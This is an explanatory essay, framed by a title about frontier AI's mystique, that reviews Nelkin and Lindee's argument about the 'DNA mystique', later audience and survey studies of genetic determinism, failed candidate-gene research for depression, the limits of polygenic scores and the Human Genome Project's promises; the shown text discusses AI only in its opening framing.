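# Whether frontier AI has a mystique like the gene's, and whether it shapes regulation

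## What Nelkin and Lindee argued about the gene

The "DNA mystique" is the popular belief that DNA has near-magical power to explain and determine what a person is. The phrase comes from *The DNA Mystique* (1995), in which sociologist Dorothy Nelkin and historian of science M. Susan Lindee studied how Americans talked about genes outside the laboratory. They argued that the gene had become a public symbol, credited with powers that genetics had never shown it to have, and that people were using the symbol to justify social policy.

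Some critics now make the same complaint about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). They say that companies and journalists have turned AI into a myth and that legislators are regulating the myth. Others answer that the comparison fails because anyone can watch an AI system carry out a task, whereas nobody could watch a "gene for" crime at work. Still others accept that AI's abilities are real but reject the picture of AI as a new species. Judging between these views requires knowing what Nelkin and Lindee claimed about the gene and how well they supported it.

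### The book and its setting

The book came out while the US government was paying for the Human Genome Project, the effort to map the complete set of human genetic instructions. In *The Jurisprudence of Genetics* (1992), Nelkin and the law professor Rochelle Dreyfuss had already put the project's expected cost at about three billion dollars over three to fifteen years and called it the largest biology project in the history of science.

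The project's sponsors expected it to cause social problems and set aside money to study them. In November 1990 the two federal agencies in charge announced a working group on ethical, legal and social issues. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* lists how the project might change ideas of "disease", "normalcy" and "humanness" among the field's research priorities for 1991. Vines (1997), in *Don't blame it on the gene*, reported from an interview with Nelkin that she served on the project's ethics committee, so she was fairly close to the project whose sales talk she criticised. She died in 2003, and a second edition of her book with Lindee, with a new introduction and conclusion, followed in 2004.

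Nelkin and Lindee drew on mass culture: soap operas, comic books, advertisements, childcare manuals, news stories and court cases, nearly all of them American. Kirkus Reviews, writing about *The DNA Mystique*, singled out *Tainted Blood*, a television film in which a tendency to murder passes from mother to child. The book's chapter titles suggest an argument that moves from what people saw in the gene to what they did with it. A history of eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children, is followed by "Sacred DNA", "The Molecular Family" and "Elvis's DNA", and then by "Absolution: Locating Responsibility and Blame" and "Genetic Essentialism Applied".

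### Gene, icon, essentialism, determinism

Technically, a gene is a section of DNA that codes for a protein. In *The Gene as a Cultural Icon*, an essay on DNA in visual art, Nelkin (1996) called it the unit of heredity, a sequence carrying information that helps to form living cells. She added that in its biological reality it is "text without context, data without dimension", meaning that we can learn very little about a life from a sequence alone.

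A cultural icon stands in public life for ideas well beyond its technical meaning. Genes code for proteins, but in Nelkin's view the gene had also become "a convenient way to explore the essence of identity". Her essay gives many examples. The artist Larry Miller drew up a certificate in 1993 on which the signer, "an Original Human", copyrights his own genetic code. Kevin Clarke made portraits by writing the letters of a sitter's DNA sequence over an image he associated with that person. Newspaper illustrators drew the rungs of the double helix as prison bars and its strands as the strings of a puppet. In a cartoon by Nick Downes, a geneticist named Madame Rosa waits for clients next door to a fortune-teller.

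Genetic essentialism is the view that a person's true self is equivalent to their genes. Dreyfuss and Nelkin (1992) described it as the belief that personal traits are permanent, predictable and settled at conception, so that anyone who knew them fully could largely explain what a person has done and predict what the person will do. Genetic determinism is the belief that genes alone, or almost alone, fix a person's traits and behaviour. Nelkin tended not to distinguish the two. Lillydahl and Clayton (2025) distinguish them more clearly in *DNA Doesn't Lie*, a study of the television crime drama *Law & Order: Special Victims Unit*. They treat essentialism as a mistake about who a person is and determinism as a mistake about what a person will do.

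In one episode they discuss, a detective discovers a half-brother and suspects him of stalking a woman. The half-brother rejects determinism, protesting that having a rapist for a father does not make him a rapist. But he expresses essentialism later, when the two find that they like the same food and music and he remarks that it is "in the blood". The distinction matters in court, where a judge may rely on essentialism to decide who counts as a child's mother and on determinism to decide whether an offender could have acted otherwise.

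### From sales talk to social policy

Nelkin and Lindee's explanation begins with scientists who had an expensive project to promote. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist and one of the project's leaders, would take out a compact disc during public talks and say "This is you". Other geneticists called the genome the Bible, the Holy Grail or the Book of Man. They described DNA as the "master molecule" and compared reading it to consulting a medical crystal ball. Nelkin considered these metaphors largely "instrumental", a way of making a costly science look important enough to fund. *Prof says DNA has become modern-day soul* (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1996) covers a lecture in which Lindee made a related point about DNA, that many people in science and the fertility business "have a stake in its place".

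Metaphors alone are weak evidence of motive. *Metaphors of Morality in the Human Genome Project* (Dreger, 2000) provides better evidence. It studies the rhetoric that James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and the project's first director, used to persuade Congress to fund it, so at least some of this language was addressed to a known funder.

Dreyfuss and Nelkin conceded that scientists usually qualified their claims, but the qualifications were easily lost. Logos' *Sheldon Krimsky and Jeremy Gruber, eds., Genetic Explanations* quotes at length Watson's best-known line on the subject, that people once thought their fate was in the stars and now know that "in large measure" it is in their genes. Dreyfuss and Nelkin, who were criticising this sort of talk, quoted him without the "in large measure". A contributor to The New York Review of Books challenged the metaphors at the time,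 making fun of the Grail comparison and asking how a mere molecule could be the cause of itself and of everything else.

Nelkin and Lindee argued that writers and producers outside science picked up this language because it matched what people already believed about identity, family, gender and race. Some of these beliefs came from eugenics. Between about 1900 and 1935, popular authors described the "germplasm", the hereditary material, as the bodily origin of crime and "feeblemindedness". In an informal survey, Nelkin and Lindee found at least 500 such titles by non-scientists in the United States alone.

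The other source was the Christian soul. The soul marks a person's identity and survives death, and in popular stories DNA does both. In the book's words, it is "a soul-like entity, a holy and immortal relic". American anti-abortion writers made the link explicit by describing the DNA sequence as the letters of a divine alphabet. Beliefs about blood and kinship also contributed. Dreyfuss and Nelkin pointed to guides that urged adoptees to find their birth parents, and to infertile couples who hired surrogate mothers to have a genetically related child.

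On Nelkin and Lindee's account, scientists drew the idea from beliefs they already shared with the public, and their authority then made those beliefs look like findings.

People used the image in two ways that matter for policy. They used it to explain behaviour, attributing good and bad character to good and bad genes in celebrities and criminals alike. They also used it to shift blame. If violence lies in an individual's DNA, the state and society need not answer for the conditions in which violence grows. Nelkin and Lindee thought this explained why genetic explanations appealed to neoconservatives who wanted to discredit the egalitarian ideas of the 1960s. Nelkin told Vines more bluntly that behavioural genetics seemed to show that however much money went into social services, "it is not going to do much good".

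The image did not favour one side, though. Publishers Weekly's *The DNA Mystique* (1995) noted that arguments from genetic determinism are malleable, and two California disciplinary cases from 1990 illustrate this. Two lawyers, Baker and Ewaniszyk, had misappropriated clients' money, and both blamed substance abuse that they had apparently since brought under control. The state's Supreme Court put Baker on probation but disbarred Ewaniszyk, finding Baker's plea stronger because he had a genetic predisposition to alcoholism. Dreyfuss and Nelkin observed that the same premise supports the opposite result, since a man genetically predisposed to drink is arguably the worse risk. They acknowledged that Baker's conduct may have been less serious, or his abstinence longer, but the court did not rely on either difference.

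### One case from start to finish

*Johnson v. Calvert*, a California custody dispute, includes every stage of the process and shows how hard the last stage is to prove. Mark and Crispina Calvert could not have a child unaided because Crispina had had a hysterectomy. In January 1990 they signed a contract with Anna Johnson, who agreed for $10,000 to carry an embryo made from their egg and sperm and to give up any parental rights. The relationship soured, both sides sued, and the boy was born that September. A month later Judge Richard Parslow ruled that Johnson had no parental rights. No American judge had previously ruled on the claim of a surrogate with no genetic tie to the baby, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Genetic Parents Win Sole Custody in Surrogate Case* (1990).

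The scientific claim came from studies of twins in Minnesota, which researchers had used to argue that heredity shapes intelligence and personality. Parslow told the court that genes govern how a person walks and talks and how long he will live. He said of the researchers, "They have upped the intelligence ratio of genetics to 70 percent now." He misread the figure, because twin studies estimate how much of the *variation* in a trait across the people studied is associated with variation in their genes. They do not measure what share of one child's intelligence came from his genes, and they have no bearing on who should raise him.

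Parslow drew on the older belief about blood as well as the science. He noted how strongly people need genetically related children and described the Calverts and the boy as "a family unit, all genetically related". He relied on this idea in denying the woman who had given birth any legal claim. Dreyfuss and Nelkin concluded that the court had treated the child as "a packet of genes".

That conclusion goes too far. Nelkin and Lindee wrote that the judge could have based the decision on the contract or on the child's best interest, but he relied on both as well as on genetics. The Los Angeles Times reported that he held the contract legal and enforceable, declined to "split this child emotionally between two mothers", and found substantial evidence that Johnson had not bonded with the baby before she filed suit. Contemporaries disagreed about which reason mattered most. The Christian Science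 Monitor's *Surrogate Ruling Breaks Ground*, labeled "Nature versus nurture", stressed the emphasis on genetics. A later comment in the Los Angeles Times (1993) praised the judge for putting the child's welfare first.

The appeal weakens the genetic reading further. In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the majority of the Supreme Court of California held that state law recognised both genetic relationship and giving birth as proof of motherhood, and preferred neither. When one woman has the genetic relationship and another gives birth, the natural mother is the one who intended to bring the child into being and raise it as her own. The Calverts therefore kept their son on the basis of intention. The court drew on an article by the legal scholar Marjorie Shultz. Dreyfuss and Nelkin, who had objected to the earlier reasoning but not the outcome, had endorsed the same article in a 1992 footnote.

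So a judge did repeat the gene's image from the bench. It probably did not decide the case, and it did not become the legal rule.

### How far the method carries

Nelkin and Lindee collected striking examples, interpreted them closely and based their argument on the examples taken together. Jon Turney, a specialist in science communication at University College London, reviewed the book for Times Higher Education. His review, *A secular version of the soul* (1995), described their method as "story-telling rather than sampling frames". He pointed out that the supply of gene talk is practically unlimited, so examples are easy to find and their overall effect is very hard to judge. An equally resourceful search would probably find many stories in which upbringing beats heredity.

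Turney thought Nelkin and Lindee were right to claim a renewed emphasis on genetic determinism. As a British reader he recognised the picture, though he suspected that British references to the power of genes were more often ironic. Nelkin and Lindee showed scientists and popular writers using the same language, and they claimed that the science caught on because it fitted existing beliefs. Turney's more damaging criticism was that they said little about how the science and those beliefs came together. Without that, a reader cannot tell whether geneticists' sales talk changed anyone's mind or simply gave people a modern vocabulary for what they already thought.

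Interpretation is also a problem, because a story with an essentialist character is not necessarily essentialist itself. Lillydahl and Clayton read plot summaries of all 458 episodes from the first twenty seasons of *Special Victims Unit* and watched 38 that dealt with genetics outside forensic work. The scripts often raised essentialist and determinist ideas, but gave equal or greater weight to the case against them. Detectives in these episodes say "DNA doesn't lie" five times, and in three of the five the DNA evidence misleads the investigation. The study covers only one programme, which began four years after the book appeared, and it gives the researchers' interpretation, not the audience's. Still, the show is very popular and belongs to the genre where one would expect the mystique to be strongest.

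Nelkin and Lindee knew that such material could be ambiguous. They judged the 1934 film *Tomorrow's Children* both fiercely hereditarian and opposed to eugenics. In the film, a court orders the sterilisation of a blameless young woman because of her family's drinking and mental handicap, and relents only when her mother confesses that her daughter is adopted. It is unclear what audiences took from the film. Settling such questions requires counting and interviewing, which the communication scholar Celeste Condit later did.

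Nelkin and Lindee's account and method are still in use. In the student project *Fear, Identity, Obsession*, Gillmor and Richards (2026) apply the method to a 2025 jeans advertisement that punned on the actress Sydney Sweeney's "great genes", and to songs, video games and political speeches. The examples show that the gene is still an icon, but they cannot show how many people believe what the icon implies.

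### Five questions for any technology

Nelkin and Lindee's argument about the gene consists of separate claims, each needing its own kind of evidence. Some can be true of a technology when others are not. The claims can be phrased as questions that apply equally well to things other than DNA.

1. **Is there an icon?** The thing must stand in public life for ideas well beyond its technical meaning. Examples are good evidence here, if there are enough of them from different places, and this is where Nelkin and Lindee are strongest.

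2. **Does it claim more than the science shows?** Answering this means setting the popular claim beside the research of the same date, with the researchers' qualifications left in. The answer can change as the science does.

3. **Do people believe it?** A content analysis, which counts what a sample of texts says using fixed categories and trained coders, can show what the public was offered. Only surveys and audience studies, which ask what readers or viewers took from a text, can show what the public accepted. Nelkin and Lindee largely inferred belief from the material itself.

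4. **Do people use it to place or remove responsibility?** The two California lawyers are the pattern to look for: someone escapes blame, or someone else acquires it, because of what the icon supposedly does. The direction may vary from case to case.

5. **Can a law be traced to it, and not to an event, a test result or lobbying?** For the gene, the obvious candidates are the sterilisation laws of the early twentieth century and the later statutes against genetic discrimination. Finding the icon's language in a speech or a judgment is not enough, as *Johnson v. Calvert* shows, because officials often have several reasons and state the most familiar one. Stronger evidence would be a provision that makes sense only if the popular image is true.

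## Whether the press and the public believed that genes are destiny

Nelkin and Lindee collected examples of talk about genes and largely assumed that Americans believed what the examples implied. Celeste Condit, of the University of Georgia, spent about ten years testing that assumption. She counted what newspapers and magazines printed, asked readers how they interpreted it, and recorded the words people used for genes unprompted. Her work is the strongest case that the DNA mystique was overstated. Her work and later surveys suggest that images of the gene as destiny were common, but that the people studied only partly believed them, and believed them far more about some traits than others.

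### What the press printed

In *Determinism and Mass-media Portrayals of Genetics*, Condit, Ofulue and Sheedy (1998) measured how far a sample of 250 newspaper articles and 722 magazine articles from 1919 to 1995 attributed human traits to genes. They found that coverage of medical genetics was associated with less attribution of human traits to genes. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the genome project had caused a wave of determinism as medical genetics filled the news.

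Condit developed the argument in her book *The Meanings of the Gene* (1999). According to a review in American Scientist (2000), she found that magazine writers treated heredity as uniform and predictable before 1935 and as a lottery in the 1940s, and that in the 1980s and 1990s they gave a more complicated account in which the genome was a starting point. A summary by the bioethics centre CBHD describes a persistent debate in the popular media and lists the fear that genes decide our fate as one of three lasting public worries. If writers kept raising that fear, the idea was familiar but disputed.

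More recent counts fit this picture. *Scientific clickbait*, a 2024 analysis of how news sites and blogs cover studies that scan whole genomes for links to traits, found that deterministic language made up 16.2 per cent of the framing it measured, while language that treats genes as one influence among several made up 35.8 per cent. The idea that a single gene causes a single disease or trait came up about 160 times in the articles. Only 50 of these passages made that simplification, 26 of them about grey hair, and in another 66 the writer argued against it. A researcher who only counted mentions of the idea would have recorded those 66 denials as determinism.

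The press still exaggerated what genes could do, though. *Portrayal of psychiatric genetics in Australian print news media, 1996–2009* cites earlier research that found determinism in American news giving way to "genetic optimism", the expectation that gene research will soon bring cures. *Transforming our future by unlocking the power of DNA* (2026), which examines 186 British news items on genomic testing, similarly finds that journalists tended to present the tests as the result of amazing technological progress. In stories about newborn screening, they often treated diagnosis and prediction as nearly the same thing. Such coverage overstates what DNA can tell us, but more about medicine than about character.

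Article counts also miss much of what Nelkin and Lindee studied. *Mixed Reviews Seen for Media Coverage of Gene Research* (Clancy, 1999) reported on a panel of scientists, journalists and other scholars who generally thought well of the stories but complained about the headlines and pictures. One panellist, the molecular biologist and lawyer Pilar Ossorio, described a *Life* cover on which a bright strand of DNA loomed over a list of words including "aggression", "obesity" and "optimism". A careful article inside would not have corrected the impression that cover gave someone who saw it only on a news-stand. Nelkin and Lindee could therefore be right about the covers even if Condit, Ofulue and Sheedy were right about the articles.

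Television raises a different problem because a researcher has to decide what a whole story implies. Lillydahl and Clayton studied *Law & Order: Special Victims Unit* and found that the scripts gave the case against essentialism and determinism at least as much weight as the case for them, which supports Condit's side. However, they chose their 38 episodes for two themes that are already objections to the mystique: that DNA is only one part of kinship, and that an inherited tendency does not remove personal choice. Since 43 episodes had genetic plots outside forensic work, this choice probably excluded few and cannot explain the whole result.

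Interpretations of single episodes are more open to dispute. In "Paternity", a man learns that his three-year-old son is not biologically his. A detective insists that the boy is still his son, but when the biological father sues for custody, the man kills his wife, and the child goes to the biological father by default. Lillydahl and Clayton interpret the episode as supporting the detective's view. A viewer might as easily remember that a DNA test destroyed a family and that the genetic parent got the child.

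### What readers made of it

A researcher who infers what people believed from what the press printed has to assume that people absorb what they read. Bates (2005), in *Public culture and public understanding of genetics*, called this the transmission model of communication, in which the audience receives the sender's idea intact, and named Nelkin and Lindee among those who relied on such assumptions. An audience study does not need this assumption because it asks people what they believe.

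Condit (1999), in *How the public understands genetics*, gave 137 college students sample news articles about genetics and asked how they understood the "blueprint" metaphor and genetics in general. Critics had singled out the metaphor as a major source of determinism, presumably because a finished building follows from its plan. The largest group of students gave non-deterministic answers. They took the blueprint to mean that genes have a partial influence and change the odds of an outcome, or that people can alter what their genes do through willpower or technology. Only a small minority read the metaphor in a discriminatory way, and the largest group explicitly rejected discrimination.

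The largest group, however, may not have been a majority of the students. Faith in technology is also not obviously non-deterministic. Someone may expect doctors to repair a gene precisely because they think the gene decides the outcome. Carver, Castéra and colleagues (2017) raised this possibility in *Young Adults' Belief in Genetic Determinism, and Knowledge and Attitudes*, asking whether deterministic ideas might increase people's confidence in genetic technologies.

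Bates took a more open approach than Condit. Between August 2001 and March 2002, his research team held 25 focus groups with 216 people in three parts of Georgia, and he searched the transcripts for places where participants used films, television or news to talk about genetics. They rarely mentioned the news, but they did mention Discovery Channel documentaries, the X-Men, and *GATTACA*, a film about a society that ranks people by their genes. They usually said when a source was fictional and often doubted it. One woman took her idea of DNA from *Jurassic Park* and added, "If that stuff is true, that's how much I know." Bates concluded that people assess such material critically and use it to build their own arguments.

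Bates has better evidence that people sift media messages than that they do it well. One man confused stem cells with the brain stem because of a thriller about experiments on homeless people. Another compared medicines designed for particular racial groups to the plot of *Three the Hard Way*, a 1974 film in which white supremacists try to poison black Americans through the water supply, and advised the others in his group to take whatever white patients were taking. He was reasoning actively, and his suspicion had a basis in history, but the film still shaped his advice. Bates also reported quotations he considered representative and gave no counts, so his account of a critical public depends on selected examples, much as Nelkin and Lindee's account of a credulous one did. He also acknowledged that people might seldom mention the news because they had absorbed it so thoroughly.

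If people got their ideas about genes from the press, they should talk about genes in the press's words. In *Dynamic feelings about metaphors for genes*, Condit (2009) re-examined interviews in which 96 Americans from four ethnic groups explained why people they knew fell ill. The interviewers suggested no metaphors, and only 38 of the 96 used any, about 67 times in all. Six of those uses were "blueprint", "map" or "code", the favourite metaphors of scientists and journalists. The largest group, with 22 uses, likened a gene to a virus or equated it with a disease. In another 15, the speaker described behaviour as triggering or activating a gene.

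This finding counts against Nelkin and Lindee's account of where ideas about genes come from, but it does not show that the public was free of determinism. When the interviewers described a man with a gene that raised his risk of heart disease, one participant replied that "he's already got heart disease". Another said that "gene means disease." Condit pointed out that this is stronger than anything in the news media, where even the most deterministic reports say only that a gene causes an illness. Three participants explicitly connected genes with HIV, apparently because both can lie hidden in the body for years. One of them used the comparison to argue against fatalism, saying that a person can carry the virus for thirty years without effects "and then get hit by a bus".

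People's views also shifted within a single interview. In a smaller study of 13 people on low incomes, Condit played two messages about heart disease, one about behaviour alone and one about genes and behaviour together. After each, she asked which of four metaphors best described how genes and behaviour are related. The most deterministic was that unhealthy genes "outweigh" behaviour. After the behaviour message, one of the six people who heard it first chose this metaphor, compared with three of the seven who heard it second. These numbers are tiny, but they are a reason not to treat belief in genetic determinism as something fixed that a single question will reveal.

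### Asking about particular traits

Carver and colleagues built a questionnaire, PUGGS, to measure the belief more carefully, because they thought many existing scales were emotionally loaded. Someone who agrees that genes cause racial differences in academic ability, for instance, may be expressing a view about race more than about genes. PUGGS instead lists traits and asks how much genes and environment contribute to each, from 1 (environment only) to 5 (genes only). Seventeen experts reviewed a draft, and the team tried it on two groups of Brazilian students.

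*Exploring Relationships Among Belief in Genetic Determinism, Genetics Knowledge, and Social Factors* (Gericke, Carver and colleagues, 2017) reports the first major survey to use it, with 427 first-year students at a public university in north-east Brazil. The students' average answers varied greatly by trait.

| Trait | Average rating (1 = environment only, 5 = genes only) |
|---|---|
| Blood group | 4.91 |
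| Height | 4.15 |
| Breast cancer | 3.62 |
| Schizophrenia | 3.51 |
| Severe depression | 2.66 |
| Intelligence in adults | 2.61 |
| Violent behaviour | 2.21 |
| Alcoholism | 2.11 |
| Political beliefs | 1.30 |
| Religious beliefs | 1.24 |

The students attributed intelligence, violence and alcoholism, the traits that mattered most to Nelkin and Lindee's argument, more to environment than to genes. If anything, they attributed intelligence less to genes than the twin research that Judge Parslow misread in the *Johnson* case did. Gericke and colleagues noted that such low determinism about social traits contradicted earlier work, including the literature that had prompted them to build the questionnaire.

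The same students were much weaker on how genes work. Only 26 per cent correctly answered the item claiming that a gene codes directly for a trait or disease, although 85 per cent were right on the item about genes and environment acting together. So someone can have a crude idea of how genes work and still have a fairly sensible idea of what shapes people. Students who knew more genetics did not hold less deterministic beliefs. The sample was young, educated and Brazilian, so it cannot tell us what American adults thought in 1995, but it shows that a general question about "belief in genetic determinism" may hide the most important differences in what people believe.

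### Essentialism and support for eugenics

The best evidence on the other side is *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* (Cheung, Schmalor and Heine, 2021), which tested whether people who think of genes as fate also favour controlling who has children. Its first study had 1,350 participants, mostly American online workers with some Canadian students. Two scales measured deterministic and essentialist beliefs, with items such as "The fate of each person lies in his or her genes." A third measured support for eugenic policies, including a proposal to stop people with criminal records from having biological children.

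Both belief scales correlated with support for eugenics, at r = .27 and r = .39. r runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, here about 7 and 15 per cent. In a second study with 398 Americans, the correlations were .59 and .79, or about 35 and 62 per cent of the variation. Cheung and colleagues said they did not know why these correlations were so much larger.

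The correlation does not show how strongly participants supported eugenics, since r would have been the same if every participant's support had been one point lower. Average support was below the midpoint in both studies, at 2.14 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 2.81 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the participants were not, on the whole, eugenicists. Their average belief in determinism was just above the midpoint on one questionnaire and below it on the other, so whether they were determinists depends on the questionnaire used.

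The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Essentialist beliefs might make eugenics seem reasonable, or people who already want to restrict other people's families might welcome a theory that justifies it. Something else could also cause both, and Cheung and colleagues suggested trust in science, thinking style or education. Politics could be another factor, since conservatism correlated with both essentialist beliefs and support for eugenics in the second study.

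Careless answering may also have inflated the second study's figures. The more genetics courses its participants claimed to have taken, the more likely they were to say that a gene is a cell. Cheung and colleagues concluded that people had misunderstood the question about courses. But some participants may have agreed with whatever they read, which would raise their scores for essentialism and eugenics together. This is only a suspicion, since the researchers had excluded some participants under rules they set in advance, but it is a reason to put more weight on the smaller correlations. Even the smaller correlations show, as Condit's studies do not, that people who hold the beliefs Nelkin and Lindee described tend to hold the political views they feared.

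*Scientific supremacy* (2024) reports two experiments in which deterministic genetic explanations of health and behaviour could make people's attitudes towards other racial groups more negative. Experiments are better at showing cause, so this result is harder to reconcile with Condit's confidence in the audience than any correlation is.

### How much determinism counts

Part of the disagreement is about what "determinism" means. Meunier (2023), in *History, philosophy, and science education*, reviewed *Making Sense of Genes* (2017), in which Kostas Kampourakis set out to correct widespread genetic determinism. Meunier found that most of the studies Kampourakis cited gave weak evidence that determinism was widespread, or even evidence against it, and that Kampourakis had admitted this. Yet Meunier believed the problem was real. He thought the book defined determinism so strictly that anyone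 who mentioned environment or probability counted as free of it, because a determinist had to believe that environment makes little or no difference. By that definition, such studies can show only that the public is "not entirely naïve".

Meunier gave the example of a 2021 *Guardian* report on twins and green attitudes. The researchers stressed probability and the role of environment, and the newspaper brought in an outside expert to question them. A coder would have found little to object to. Meunier still expected most readers to come away believing that there are genes for environmentalism, though he offered no audience study to support this. His objection also applies to Condit's students. A person can say that genes are only one influence and still greatly overestimate their effect, and a study that sorts answers into deterministic and non-deterministic will miss the error. PUGGS does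 better here because respondents estimate how much genes contribute.

Counting images, then, does not measure belief, which weakens Condit's argument as well as Nelkin and Lindee's. Michael Yudell, who reviewed her book for American Scientist, thought she risked confusing public discourse with what actually happened. She had called American eugenics a "failed rhetoric" with relatively little impact, while also reporting that about 30,000 people were sterilised in its name. For those operations to happen, it was enough that legislators, judges and doctors acted as if genes were destiny, whether or not most magazine readers believed it.

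## How far the gene's image outran genetics, and what law followed

Large DNA studies now show fairly precisely how wrong the legislators and judges who treated genes as destiny were. Their view is nearly right for a few conditions, such as Huntington's disease, which is caused by a single mutation. Almost everyone who inherits the full form of that mutation and lives long enough will develop the disease. Geneticists have found nothing comparable for intelligence, ordinary criminality or depression, the kinds of traits that mattered most to Nelkin and Lindee's argument.

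### The depression genes

A "gene for" claim attributes a trait to one gene, or to a handful. From the 1990s, many researchers looked for such genes by testing candidates whose biology seemed relevant. For example, they took a gene involved in recycling the brain chemical serotonin and checked whether people with a certain version of it were more often depressed. *The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014) counted almost 200 genes that researchers had tested this way. A literature search returned more than 1,500 articles, but few research groups agreed.

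*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) tested the most popular candidate genes for depression much more rigorously. The researchers looked for effects of the 18 genes that had each been studied at least ten times, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They fixed their analyses in advance, used several definitions of depression, and checked whether a gene mattered only for people who had suffered abuse or poverty. They found no clear evidence of any such effects. As a set, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes were. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019), Matthew Keller, one of the researchers, said "There's just nothing there" and compared the field to the emperor's new clothes.

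Chance findings explain part of the failure. If researchers test 200 irrelevant genes and accept any result that chance would produce one time in twenty, they should expect about ten false discoveries, and more if they try several definitions of depression. The early samples were also small, so only large apparent effects could pass the test, which made the published effects look impressive.

This complicates Nelkin and Lindee's account, in which the public image of the gene ran ahead of the science. A journalist who accurately reported a new "depression gene" was often reporting a peer-reviewed finding. Checking the story against the research of the time would not have exposed the error, because the error was in the research. Keller said that geneticists had known for years that the approach was flawed, while hopeful researchers in psychology and elsewhere kept publishing. To learn of the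 flaw, a reader would have had to know to ask the geneticists.

*Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) describes the current view that depression does have a genetic component, in which a great many places in the genome each have a very small effect on risk.

### What a polygenic score can predict

In the *Johnson* case, Judge Parslow misread an estimate of heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a group that is associated with genetic differences. Others have misunderstood heritability too. In *Impediments to countering racist pseudoscience*, Lala, Brown and colleagues (2025) criticise news articles for often presenting it as the importance of genes in causing a trait. They also cite the psychologist Arthur Jensen's erroneous claim in 1969 that high heritability would prevent social programmes from narrowing the gap in IQ scores between black and white Americans.

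Genes can account for most of the variation in a trait without fixing the outcome. Benjamin, Laibson and colleagues (2022), in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, note that genetic factors account for 80 to 90 per cent of the variation in height, yet people today are much taller than earlier generations because they eat better. They also cite the economist Arthur Goldberger's point that glasses would still work even if all differences in eyesight were genetic.

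A polygenic score, or polygenic index, adds up many small genetic effects. Researchers compare the DNA of a large group at millions of points where people commonly differ, and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a trait. To score a new person, they count that person's copies of each variant (0, 1 or 2), multiply each count by the estimated effect, and add up the results. Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, did this for years of schooling with about three million people. They identified 3,952 variants, the typical one associated with 1.4 extra weeks of school. Their score, based on about a million variants, accounted for 12 to 16 per cent of the variation in schooling, averaging about 13 per cent.

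An index that explains 13 per cent of the variation in schooling barely narrows the range of likely outcomes for one person. Suppose that people in some country complete 14 years of schooling on average, with a standard deviation of three years, so that about 95 per cent of them have between 8 and 20 years. The correlation between the index and schooling is the square root of 0.13, or about 0.36. For a woman who scores one standard deviation below average, the best guess is therefore 12.9 years, which is 0.36 × 3, or about 1.1 years, below the average. The standard deviation around that guess is 3 × √(1 − 0.13), or about 2.8 years, so 95 per cent of people with her score should have between roughly 7 and 18½ years.

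The real data look much the same. Benjamin and colleagues report that Americans with a score like hers had between about 7 and 22 years of education. Using the index to guess whether a person is in the top or bottom half for schooling would be right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Benjamin and colleagues recommend treating individual results "essentially as entertainment".

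The index is much more informative about groups. In one American sample, 71 per cent of people in the top tenth of scores had finished college, compared with 7 per cent in the bottom tenth. The index predicts schooling about as well as a mother's education, which explains around 15 per cent of the variation, and better than household income, which explains around 7 per cent. So it is also wrong to dismiss genetic influence on schooling altogether.

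However, much of what the index picks up is not the effect of a person's own genes. Benjamin and colleagues illustrate this with chopsticks. A search for DNA differences between people who use them and people who don't would find some, because some variants are more common in people of Asian ancestry, but none of those variants would cause anyone to use chopsticks. Parents create a similar problem because they provide both the genes and the home. When Okbay and colleagues held the parents' scores constant, only about 31 per cent of the index's explanatory power remained as a direct effect, or about 4 of the 13 percentage points. For height, the figure was 83 per cent. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (2026) found 26 variants linked to school achievement, but only one passed the same threshold after the researchers allowed for the parents' genes.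 Part of that drop reflects the lower precision of family comparisons, since the number of variants linked to height also fell, from 98 to five.

The index also depends on the society in which researchers measure it. *Genetic associations with education have increased and are patterned by socioeconomic context* (2026) compares people born in 1946, 1958 and 1970, a period in which the share with degrees rose from about 9 to 31 per cent. Genetic prediction of schooling improved from one group to the next. *The genetic lottery goes to school* (2025) reports that better schools compensate for genetic differences between pupils. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that genes are destiny, because they suggest that the influence of genes depends on when and where a person goes to school.

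### What the genome project promised

On 26 June 2000 President Bill Clinton celebrated the first survey of the human genome with its leading scientists, Francis Collins of the public project and Craig Venter of the company Celera. The White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)* (2000) records promises of very different kinds from Clinton and Venter. Clinton expected genome science to revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". He could imagine people two generations later knowing cancer "only as a constellation of stars". Venter saw at least the potential to bring cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes".

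The technical promises were the best kept. Clinton promised a virtually error-free sequence within three years, and the project announced a finished version in April 2003, although about 8 per cent of the genome remained unsequenced until 2022. He also mentioned drugs, then in trials, that targeted faulty genes in leukaemia and breast cancer. One drug of this type, imatinib, won American approval in 2001 and turned a usually fatal leukaemia into a disease that most patients can live with.

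The broad medical promises did worse. Cancer still kills more than 600,000 Americans a year. The Center for Genetics and Society's *20 Years After the Human Genome was Mapped, Where Are We?* points out that the first gene therapy to win federal approval came 17 years after the ceremony and cost $475,000 per treatment. In a 1999 lecture, Collins imagined a doctor in 2010 using genetic tests to work out the risks of a patient who smoked and had high cholesterol. Joyner and Paneth (2019) judged in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true* that the lecture's predictions had failed. Collins acknowledged in 2010 that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

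The speakers have some defence. Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?* noted that neither Clinton nor the scientists had promised magical cures by 2010, and Clinton's deadline of two generations has not passed. The trade magazine GEN argued that bold targets had spurred the project to finish early. That is a good argument about sequencing, where everyone knew what finishing would involve, but a weaker one about curing diseases whose causes nobody yet understood.

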